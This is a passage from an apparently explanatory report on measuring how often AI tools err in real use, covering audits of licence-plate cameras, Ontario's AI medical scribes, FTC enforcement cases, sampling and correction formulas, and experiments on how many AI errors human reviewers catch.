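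A false match can also occur when both the list entry and the camera's reading are incomplete. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes a writer whom police arrested in a car with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM. The stolen plate was 34 03 DTM, but the police report and Flock's system recorded it as 34 DTM, without the small number in the middle. Flock's cameras also missed the small number on the writer's plate, so the two matched. CBS News' *Plymouth City Council votes to terminate contract with Flock* describes what appears to be the same case, in which police in Plymouth, Minnesota, blamed an incorrect entry in a national database. Flock said at the time that an alert should be only one part of an investigation.

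We can't calculate an overall error rate from the Los Angeles figures. The police did not record what happened after alerts from their roof-mounted cameras, and the inspector general found that records of officers' actions were incomplete in general. Officers took no action on 4,575 of 5,911 plates, according to 404 Media, but they may have been busy with another incident, so we can't count those alerts as errors. To learn its error rate from its staff's ordinary work, a company would need them to record both what they corrected and why they ignored an output.

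### Note-taking tools in Ontario

An AI scribe drafts a medical note from a conversation between a doctor and a patient. Health care providers in Ontario, Canada, can buy one from a list of 20 approved vendors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, chose the vendors.

Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes the tools produced. The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained inaccuracies.

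| Type of error | Approved vendors (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Invented information, such as a blood test that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key details of the patient's mental health missing from at least one note | 17 |
| Key details of the patient's mental health missing from both notes | 6 |

The table counts vendors, not notes, and includes a vendor that made an error in either of its two notes. The 12 out of 20 vendors that named the wrong drug therefore produced between 12 and 24 notes with that error, or 30% to 60% of the 40 notes. The mental health count can be more exact. If the six vendors in the last row are among the 17 in the row above, 23 of the 40 notes left out something important.

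Even these rates apply to only two conversations. If one recording included a drug name unusually hard to make out, many tools may have failed on the same word, and testing more vendors on that recording would not have made the result more representative. The audit is good evidence that the approved tools made serious mistakes, but a doctor can't use it to predict how many of next week's notes will contain one.

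The auditor also explains how these tools passed. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Vendors needed 371 points in total but had no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed. On average, the approved vendors scored 12 out of 20 for accuracy and 136 out of 159 for presence in Ontario.

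The vendors also produced the notes offline and sent them in. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor notes that nobody could rule out editing or repeated attempts at a recording. A vendor that ran each recording five times and sent the best note would have benefited from the selection effect described earlier. The auditor recommends live demonstrations, which would make such selection harder, but two recordings would still be far too few to estimate an error rate.

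Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored requirements together already gave accuracy enough weight. The mandatory requirements, which came first, included producing comprehensive notes, but vendors only had to declare that they met them.

The tested versions of the tools were at least a year old when the audit came out in May 2026, because Supply Ontario's list took effect in April 2025. Newer versions may be better, but a doctor would need a new test to know by how much. Doctors may also catch errors when they review the notes. OntarioMD, which helps doctors in the province use digital tools, has issued guidelines telling them to do this review, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had done it. Experiments on reviewers, covered in a later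 section, give a better idea of how many errors such checks catch.

### A vendor's test of 214 people

The same audit examines a service that will let Ontarians prove their identity online. The service's software compares faces and checks that the person on the video is real. If it works less well for some groups, those groups will face more rejections and delays when using government services.

The vendor gave the government two test reports. The first, from 2022, acknowledged that its sample of 214 people was "too small" and not diverse enough. The second, from 2023, tested whether the system could detect attempts to fool it. That test included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70, so reweighting the results could not have shown how well the system works for people aged 31 to 50.

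A sample of 214 can be large enough to give a rough overall figure but far too small to give a useful one for a small group. A group that made up 5% of the sample would contain about 11 people. Even if the system correctly accepted all 11, the true rate at which it wrongly rejects people in that group could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

The ministry responsible did not challenge these limitations and, at the time of the audit, had no plan for more representative tests. It has since said that it is introducing the service in phases, testing it with a more diverse group of users, and letting people verify their identity in person instead. The auditor has not yet checked these statements. The vendor itself disclosed the most important weakness, so the ministry could have found it by reading the report.

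### Enforcement cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make misleading claims about their products. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. If half the test texts were written by AI, guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

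The FTC attributed the gap to a difference in case mix. Workado had said that it developed the tool on a wide range of text, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model classified only academic writing effectively. If the 98% figure was right for academic text, a customer with equal amounts of academic and general text would get about 75% accuracy, and one who checked only blog posts would get about 53%. The settlement bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

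In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which had claimed that its scanners at the entrances of schools and other buildings used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools and set off alarms for ordinary items such as laptops. In one school, a student stabbed another with a seven-inch knife that the scanner had not detected. To support a claim that a scanner finds weapons and ignores everything else, a vendor needs to report both sensitivity and specificity, measured at the same scanner setting.

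Evolv replied that the case was about its past marketing rather than whether its system worked. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and barred the company from making unsupported claims, but it did not establish what share of weapons the scanners detect.

The third case is closer to Ontario's. Pieces Technologies advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 for its software, which summarises hospital patients' records. The attorney general of Texas investigated and concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024 but denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure.

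The state did not publish an error rate, so we don't know how large the gap was, or whether there was one. To support such a claim by the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, that would take a doctor 25,000 hours. The result would also depend on what counts as severe. Under the settlement, Pieces has to explain how it defines and calculates any such measure it advertises, or have an independent auditor assess it.

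### How these cases came to light

All three enforcement cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the allegations at trial. The agencies had also chosen companies whose claims they already had reason to doubt. If an agency investigates ten of 1,000 vendors and finds that all ten exaggerated, the share of all vendors that exaggerate could still be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

Roseville's result has a similar limitation, because it may not hold in other cities. Flock says its cameras are in more than 6,000 communities, and a police department that has little trouble with them has less reason to count misreads. Other cities may also have newer cameras or mount them closer to the road. The Roseville police did classify all 1,427 alerts in their analysis, so the 71% does not come from selecting the worst ones.

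Ontario's audit covers every approved vendor instead of only those that attracted complaints, so it is stronger evidence that errors were common among the approved tools. It doesn't show how the tools compare with their vendors' claims, because the auditor did not report what accuracy each vendor had advertised.

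## Measuring the error rate on the buyer's own cases

The insurer can measure the tool's error rate on a few hundred documents from its own post, but it can't calculate that rate from other buyers' results. Staff define what counts as an error, draw a random sample, establish the right answers, run the tool, and compare its outputs with those answers. A mistake at any of these steps can distort the result, however large the sample is.

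### What counts as an error

The insurer should define an error before anyone sees the results, because people will be tempted to excuse some errors afterwards. The definition should follow the insurer's own filing rules and settle awkward cases, such as a document in the right folder but attached to the wrong claim. It should also grade errors by severity, since a misfiled complaint can make the insurer miss a legal deadline, while a misfiled invoice may only waste a few minutes of someone's time.

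Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used an AI model called Jev to find crashes involving a pregnant person in about five million Texas police reports. They gave their human readers and the model the same criteria, word for word. If the instructions had differed, a disagreement between a reader and the model might have come from the wording. They also decided in advance to count crashes rather than people, so a report that mentions two pregnant people counts as one crash.

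Sometimes a buyer can record only a stand-in for the outcome it cares about. In *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) predicted which tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, would become homeless within a year. They counted people as homeless if they used the county's homelessness services, which leaves out anyone who only slept in a car or on a friend's sofa. They think most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, especially in winter, but the same definition would miss more people in a warmer place.

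### Drawing the sample

The insurer should draw the sample at random from everything the tool would receive, including illegible pages. A computer can pick 400 documents by their arrival numbers. If staff chose "typical" documents, they would probably leave out awkward ones, and the insurer would have a test set much like the vendor's. The sample should also cover several weeks, because the post in a quiet week differs from the post after a storm. The vendor shouldn't receive the sample before the test, because the documents could end up in the training data.

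Documents that arrive together are often alike, so 20 batches of 20 documents provide less information than 400 documents picked separately. To allow for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of documents in a batch and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same batch. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.1, the 400 documents provide about as much information as 138 independent ones.

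### Establishing the right answers

The people who decide the right answers should not see the tool's answers, because they may accept a folder that merely looks plausible. Rafe and Das showed their readers only the text of each report, in shuffled order, and let them see the model's answer only after they had committed to their own.

Two people separately read 229 of the reports and differed on 21. They gave opposite answers on only five, which the study lead settled. The model's answers on those five were also uncertain. On most of the other 16, one reader had chosen "uncertain". If the insurer's readers disagreed much more often than this, its filing rules would probably need rewriting before the test could continue.

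Rafe and Das left out 15 of their 407 reports because a reader had marked them as uncertain. Leaving out hard cases can inflate accuracy, so they also calculated the results with every uncertain report counted against the model. Sensitivity would have been at least 99.7% instead of 99.9%, and specificity at least 97.1% instead of 100%.

Even careful readers make mistakes, and these distort the measured error rate. Suppose the tool really misfiles 12.3% of documents. The readers' answers expose 95% of these errors, but they also make 3% of the correct outputs look wrong. The measured error rate is then 0.95 × 12.3% + 0.03 × 87.7% = 14.3%. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which Rafe and Das also use, reverses the distortion:

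corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is 95%, the share of wrong outputs that the readers' answers flag, and specificity is 97%, the share of correct outputs that they confirm. The formula gives a corrected error rate of (0.143 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 12.3%. The insurer could estimate sensitivity and specificity by asking its most experienced staff to reread part of the sample.

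The correction works badly when errors are rare. With a true error rate of 2%, the same readers would produce a measured rate of 4.8%, and about three in five of the apparent errors would be the readers' mistakes. If the insurer then estimated the readers' specificity at 96% instead of the true 97%, the formula would give an error rate of 0.9% instead of 2%.

Readers who share the tool's mistakes distort the result in the other direction. If readers saw the tool's answers and accepted a quarter of its errors, but made no other mistakes, the measured rate would fall from 12.3% to 9.2%.

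### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, the tool processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its outputs, so it can't influence the outcomes it is tested against. Mass General Brigham tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way.

Vajiac and colleagues tested their homelessness model for a year without letting it affect who got help. Tenants in Allegheny County who need help with rent have to ask for it and join a waiting list. The researchers wanted the county to help the tenants most likely to become homeless first. On 1 September 2022, they used their model to list the 100 tenants at highest risk, the number the county can help in a month, while the county kept using its waiting list. By the end of August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. About 2% of all tenants facing eviction do so within a year.

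Tests on past data had suggested that about 20 of the 100 would, so Vajiac and colleagues treat the silent run as confirmation. The result is encouraging, but with only 100 people the 95% interval runs from 15% to 31%. It also comes from a single starting date, and in the tests on past data the figure for one of the two best types of model ranged from 14% to 25% depending on the date.

A silent run also keeps information from after the date of the prediction out of the inputs, because that information doesn't exist yet. Such information had inflated the results of an early version. One input recorded whether a person's age was an estimate, and it strongly predicted homelessness. The county's database replaced missing ages when people later used a social service, so the input reflected events after the prediction date.

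Nobody acted on the model's list, but 12 of the 100 tenants on it received rental assistance through the waiting list, and only four of those 12 used homelessness services. If the assistance kept some of the other eight housed, the model had correctly identified more than 22 people at risk. The silent run couldn't show whether offering help to everyone on the model's list would prevent homelessness, so the researchers were planning a randomized trial.

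The insurer would need weeks rather than a year, because its readers can establish the right folder as soon as a document arrives. It could have the tool sort every document for a month while staff file the post as usual. The readers would still have to check the random sample, because busy staff misfile documents too, so their routine filing isn't a good enough reference standard. The insurer would be paying for the tool during that month without saving any work.

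### What 400 documents can show

Suppose the tool misfiles 49 of the 400 documents, or 12.3%. For a quick margin of error, the insurer can use this formula, in which p is the measured error rate and n is the number of documents:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 12.3% plus or minus 3.2 percentage points. Wilson's method, which is more reliable when errors are few, gives a 95% interval of about 9.4% to 15.8%. The insurer should therefore expect between 9,400 and 15,800 misfiled documents a year before review. At the vendor's error rate of 4%, the sample would have contained about 16 errors instead of 49, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

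A smaller sample would have been enough to reject the vendor's 4% figure. Twelve errors in 100 documents would give an interval of 7.0% to 19.8%, which excludes 4% but is too wide for planning how much to review. Halving the margin of error from the 400-document sample would require about 1,600 documents.

If a check of 300 documents found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1% by the rule of three, which for the insurer is 1,000 documents a year. Similarly, if none of the 49 errors delayed a formal complaint, such delays could still occur in as many as 3 in 400 documents, or 750 a year.

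Software can understate this uncertainty. Rafe and Das found no false positives among the 27 reports without a pregnancy in their sample, so they measured a specificity of 100%. A common method calculates an interval by drawing repeatedly from the sample, but draws from a sample without errors never contain one, so the interval was 100% to 100%. For their final estimate, they used a probability distribution that allowed for undetected errors. In a simple random sample, finding no errors in 27 cases would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 10.5%.

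### Sampling a rare type more heavily

Only about 40 of the insurer's 400 documents would be of the type missing from the vendor's test. If the tool misfiled 18 of them, the interval for that type's error rate would be 31% to 60%, or roughly 3,100 to 6,000 errors a year. That range is still wide, but it is much narrower than the 0 to 10,000 that the vendor's data allowed.

The insurer can instead sample a fixed number of documents of each type and weight the results. Each document's weight is the number of documents of that type received in a year divided by the number of that type sampled.

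| Type | Received a year | Sampled | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60,000 | 100 | 2 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Hard | 30,000 | 100 | 22 | 300 | 6,600 |
| Missing from the vendor's test | 10,000 | 200 | 90 | 50 | 4,500 |
| All | 100,000 | 400 | 114 | | 12,300 |

The weighted error rate is 12.3%. Without the weights it would appear to be 28.5% (114 out of 400), because half the sample comes from the type the tool handles worst. The interval for the missing type narrows to 38–52%, while the margin of error on the total rate stays at about three percentage points. If the insurer cared only about the total rate, it would do better to draw about half the sample from hard documents, which are common and which the tool often gets wrong.

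This method requires the insurer to know each document's type before it samples. If staff can recognise the types only by reading everything, the insurer can group the documents by something it already has, such as the tool's confidence scores.

Rafe and Das did this with their police reports. A keyword search had picked out 6,840 reports that might mention a pregnancy. Many did not, because words like "expecting" also appear in reports about, for example, a driver who was expecting traffic to stop. Jev gave each report a probability, and the researchers sampled most heavily where its classification was least certain.

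| Probability of a pregnancy | Reports | Drawn for reading | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.30 | 1,467 | 25 | 58.7 |
| Between 0.30 and 0.95 | 292 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Above 0.95 | 5,081 | 100 | 50.8 |

The middle group contains 4% of the reports but supplied about a third of the sample. Of the 174 sampled reports with a definite answer, the model was wrong on one, a middle-group report in which it missed a pregnancy. That is an error rate of 0.57% in the sample. The missed report represents only about five of the 6,840 reports, so the weighted error rate is 0.07%, and leaving out the weights would have overstated it eightfold.

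Large weights magnify any mistake. If readers had found one missed pregnancy in the lowest group, the estimated sensitivity would have dropped from 99.9% to 98.8%. Rafe and Das therefore read 100 reports from the top group. If they had read only 15, each would have represented more than 300 reports, and one reading error could have dominated the result.

### Errors outside the cases people check

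Once a tool is in use, staff often check only the cases it flags, so they learn how many alerts are right but not how many cases the tool misses. If the insurer assumes the tool was right about every unflagged case, or calculates sensitivity from the checked cases alone, the tool will look better than it is. Statisticians call this *verification bias*.

Suppose the tool labels 5,000 of the insurer's 100,000 documents as complaints, and staff confirm 4,500 of them, so the positive predictive value is 90%. The sensitivity is unknown because nobody has looked for complaints among the other 95,000 documents. To estimate it, the insurer has to sample those documents. Even if staff read 300 of them and find no complaints, by the rule of three up to about 1% of the 95,000 could be complaints. The tool might then have missed 950 complaints, and its sensitivity could be as low as 83%.

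This takes a lot of work when the missed cases are very rare, as Rafe and Das found. Their keyword search had left about five million reports unflagged, far too many for people to read. They ran the model on a random sample of 499,306 of these, and it marked 45 as mentioning a pregnancy. Readers examined 42 of the 45 and confirmed 14, which implies that the search missed roughly 148 cases in the whole state. Adjusting for these missed cases and for the model's errors raised the estimated total from 5,333 crashes to 5,467.

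The model can help find cases the search missed only if it doesn't miss the same ones. To test this, readers went through 1,446 more unflagged reports, including all 546 to which the model had given a probability of 0.10 or more without calling them positive. None described a pregnancy, although readers couldn't settle one report. Even so, Rafe and Das calculate that there could be up to 133 more cases statewide among the reports for which the model's output was at all uncertain.

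The insurer could use a second AI system to search for missed complaints in the same way. It would still need people to read some documents that neither system had flagged.

### Weak groups behind a good average

A tool can have an acceptable overall error rate but fail badly for one group. In the homelessness project, about half of the people who became homeless had never been homeless before. Vajiac and colleagues' random forest, one of their two best models, found 55% of those with a history of homelessness and only 4% of those without one. The county would help few people who were becoming homeless for the first time if it relied on the list alone.

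Averages are even less informative for systems that predict numbers, because predictions that are too high can cancel out ones that are too low. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a commercial score that health systems use to choose patients for extra care. They used synthetic data based on the original patients' records and converted the score into a predicted number of chronic illnesses. The average prediction was 1.35 illnesses per patient, and the actual average was 1.36. But the predictions were 0.78 too low for the sickest third and 0.19 to 0.72 too high for the healthier groups. For the 3% of records with the most previous illnesses and kidney disease, the prediction was 4.3 and the actual number was 7.7.

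The same problem appeared in two systems that look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Neither had a detectable overall error, yet both gave probabilities 23 to 28 percentage points too low for one group that made up 3% of the images.

Every misfiled document adds to the overall error rate, but that rate can still hide a rare problem. If one broker sends 2% of the post and the tool misfiles 60% of it, that broker adds only 1.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. A random sample of 400 documents would contain about eight from that broker.

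The insurer could look for weak groups by dividing its results in many ways, but some groups would look bad by chance. Testing 20 groups at the usual 95% level would produce about one false alarm on average, even if none were worse than the rest. Modenesi and colleagues avoid this by forming groups on one part of the data, testing them on another, and widening the intervals to allow for the number of groups. They test a group only if it has at least 100 cases and, for yes-or-no outcomes, at least ten expected cases of each outcome. In an audit of a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, they could not test one group because a single hospital supplied more than 20% of its cases. The system might still do badly on a group that is too small to test.

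Their method can't detect bias in the recorded outcome. Black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill white patients, so testing the score against costs would not have shown that it understated Black patients' illness. Similarly, if the insurer's readers always misfile one type of document, dividing the sample into groups won't reveal the error.

### Estimates without local labels

Labelling documents takes time, so a buyer may want to estimate accuracy from the tool's outputs alone. If the tool gives a probability that each document is correctly filed, one minus the average probability is an estimate of the error rate. This works if the probabilities are reliable on the buyer's documents. The probabilities from Eniolade's kidney disease models were almost perfectly reliable in India but very unreliable in Boston, and no one could have detected the problem from the probabilities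 alone.

A buyer can also run two tools and count how often they disagree. If only one folder can be right for each document, at least one tool is wrong whenever they choose different folders. So if they disagree on 15% of documents, their error rates add up to at least 15%, and at least one tool is wrong on 7.5% or more. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on errors, because both tools can make the same mistake. Yorke's eight set-ups, for example, sometimes all chose the same topic when the human coders had chosen another.

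Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested whether buyers could at least choose the best model without local labels. They used ten methods to adapt models trained on medical images from one source to images from another, producing more than 80,000 versions. They then chose among these versions using 13 published scores that need no labels from the new source. Across eleven pairs of sources, the version picked by the best score for each pair was on average 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the best version available. The largest gap was 10.6 points, for a pneumonia model adapted to images of children's chests, where the chosen version was 79.1% accurate and the best one 89.7%.

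A hospital would probably do worse than this, because the researchers used labels to find which of the 13 scores worked best for each pair. No score was reliable throughout. On one set of eye scans, one score's correlation with true accuracy was 0.88 among models adapted by one method and −0.42 among models adapted by another. Someone who relied on it in the second case would have tended to choose worse models.

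When Xiong and colleagues chose the model that did best on 25 labelled brain scans, or on 5% of the local test images for the other organs, average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 78.2% when they used the best label-free score. With only five scans or 1% of images, it was 74.8%. The study tested ways of choosing between models, not of estimating an error rate, and covered only yes-or-no diagnoses. But a score that doesn't reliably identify the better of two models is also a poor basis for estimating how often either is wrong.

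### Combining human and machine labels

A buyer can safely use cheap machine labels if it also has enough human ones to correct them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain how. For the insurer, Y is 1 if its readers find that a document is misfiled and 0 if not, and f is the answer of a second AI system to the same question. The readers check n documents, and the second system checks those and N others. The estimated error rate is

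(average of f over the N documents) − (average of f − Y over the n documents)

The first average is the error rate according to the machine, and the second is how far the machine overstates it. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

Suppose the second system checks 20,000 documents and marks 9.0% as misfiled. On the 400 documents that people also checked, the system marks 40 (10.0%) as misfiled, while people find 49 (12.25%). The system therefore understates the error rate by 2.25 percentage points, and adding this to 9.0% gives a combined estimate of 11.25%.

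The margin depends on how often the machine and the readers disagree. If the machine found 34 of the 49 errors and wrongly marked six other documents, they disagreed on 21 documents, and the margin is about 2.3 points instead of 3.2. Without the machine, the insurer would have needed people to check about 800 documents to get that margin.

An inaccurate second system can make the estimate less precise. If it marked 50 of the 400 documents but only ten were misfiled, the margin would grow to about 4.4 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much weight the system's answers get. If they are useless, the method relies almost entirely on the human answers.

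In its basic form, the method assumes that both sets of documents are random samples of the same post and that nobody used the 400 to build or adjust the second system. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on estimating the effect of decision rules, notes that the method also needs a large supply of unlabelled cases. An insurer with 100,000 documents a year has enough, but a clinic that treats a rare disease may not.

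### Testing again after updates and over time

A measured error rate applies to one version of the tool and one period. Rafe and Das used a single fixed version of Jev, recorded that version with every request, and warn that a later version might give different results. The insurer should ask the vendor to announce updates in advance and should record which version handled each document.

After an update, the insurer can run the same 400 documents through the new version and look at the ones whose result changed. Suppose the new version correctly files 20 of the 49 documents that the old one got wrong but misfiles 12 that the old one got right, so the number of errors falls from 49 to 41. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would happen about one time in five, so the insurer can't yet conclude that the update helped. It should also check which documents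 are newly wrong, because 12 misfiled complaints may matter more than 20 corrected invoices.

The old sample can't reveal later changes in the post, so the insurer also needs new random samples. If it checks 100 documents a month and the error rate stays at 12.3%, it will usually find between 6 and 19 errors each month. If the rate rose to 20%, it would find more than 19 in a given month only about half the time, but three months of results combined would show the increase about 95% of the time. A gradual decline in accuracy may take a quarter to detect, and the insurer should take a larger sample straight away if a broker introduces a new form or the filing rules change.

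These checks should stay separate from everyday review. Reviewers see the tool's answer and often work on documents chosen because the tool was unsure, so the errors they find are neither a random sample nor a complete count. Each month, someone who can't see the tool's answers should file the randomly chosen documents from scratch.

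## Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch

A random sample gives the insurer its error rate before review. The number of misfiled documents left after review also depends on the catch rate. Researchers measure this by giving people machine outputs, some of them known to be wrong, and calculating the share of the wrong ones that people reject. The results range from about a fifth to almost nine-tenths.

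*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a clerk accepts a tool's suggestion of the wrong folder. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. For example, if a tool that normally highlights legal deadlines highlights none in a letter, the clerk may not look for one.

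### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

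Chanda and colleagues also report that physicians resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. This is not a catch rate, because it covers only the 48 decisions in which CORA was wrong and the physician had already chosen the right answer. In another 44 decisions, CORA and the physician both started with a wrong answer, and none of these ended with a right one. The study's counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

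| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, a catch rate of 34%. When CORA was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 cases. The physicians who used CORA therefore made 128 errors, more than the 92 it would have made alone, though they did better than physicians without it. The comparison might come out differently with real patients, because a doctor can examine them and ask further questions.

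In the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, run in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors who had unaltered recommendations.

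The 76.1% is an average over faulty and unaltered cases. If the six cases were equally hard and the two groups did equally well on the unaltered ones, the doctors with faulty advice were right in about 62% of the faulty cases. Some of these doctors may not have opened the faulty recommendations, so the figure could be lower for those who read them.

Earlier work on mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

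| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. An insurer that chose reviewers by their accuracy on easy documents could therefore miss a large difference in how well they catch the tool's errors.

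### Professionals who check drafts and ratings

The insurer's staff would check finished outputs, as the experts did in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos. About a quarter of the ratings they checked contained planted errors. The experts rejected 44% of the wrong outputs (51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives) and 10% of the correct ones. They had also rated the videos themselves and could revise their ratings, but they did so about as often after a wrong output (21%) as after a correct one (17%). The researchers conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their own rating. A company that needs reviewers to correct errors, not just notice them, should count only the corrections.

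Many clinicians now check AI-drafted notes. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of these tools in use measure time and workload, not whether clinicians catch errors. Doctors in Ontario therefore have little evidence about how many of the tools' errors they will notice, even though every note-taking tool approved there made errors in the province's test.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from this draft removed the false description, and the least experienced left it in. With only six physicians, the catch rate even for this one error could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

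In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, trainee doctors had limited time to edit summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by AI and others by physicians. Senior doctors rated the edited AI drafts equal in overall quality to the edited physician drafts, but thought the AI drafts contained slightly more invented content. Most of the inventions were minor, such as events in the wrong order.

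Review can also remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word may look odd on the page, which would make it easier to spot than an invented detail in a fluent summary. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

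With messages to patients, it can be hard to say what counts as an error. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 answers when they were given a GPT-4o draft that they could edit directly. One surgeon left in advice to wait a week before washing the hair, although he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". Yet other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated as harmful seven of the answers that began as editable drafts and 14 of those that surgeons wrote from scratch. The surgeons may have edited little partly because most of the drafts were good. The researchers planted no errors, so we can't calculate a catch rate.

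Clinicians can also avoid errors by not using a bad draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used a language model to count errors in drafts from real use. It found 0.27 apparent errors per draft in those that clinicians chose to use, against a comparison figure of 0.69. The count doesn't show how many of the errors in the used drafts clinicians fixed before sending.

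In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of short programs with planted faults. They started a third of the reviews from scratch and another third from a review by GPT-4, which had found 42% of the faults on average. The median final review identified 50% of the faults in both groups. Developers who started with GPT-4's review kept most of its comments, concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, and found few of the faults it had missed.

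Court records also show that reviewers miss errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. Nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing, so the catch rate is unknown.

### How rare the errors are

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Later experiments have found the effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

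At these rates, searchers would miss about 35 targets in 1,000 searches at the higher prevalence and three at the lower. A more accurate tool would probably leave the insurer with fewer errors after review, but the improvement would be smaller than the drop in the tool's error rate. If the vendor reduced the share of misfiled documents from 12.3% to 1%, the insurer would have to measure its catch rate again.

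*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates in practice of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases contain a target in both cancer screening and baggage checks. Rarity can't explain all the misses, since some tumours and weapons would be hard to see however common they were.

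Reviewers may miss rare errors because they stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the images contained a target, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. Most of this research involves looking for objects in pictures, and reading documents may differ, but a clerk who has approved 200 correctly filed letters in a row is in a similar position.

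### Time, plausibility and access to the source

Time pressure doesn't necessarily make people follow wrong advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in about 7% of the 560 assessments with AI advice, whether or not they were short of time. When this happened under time pressure, though, their estimates were further from the truth.

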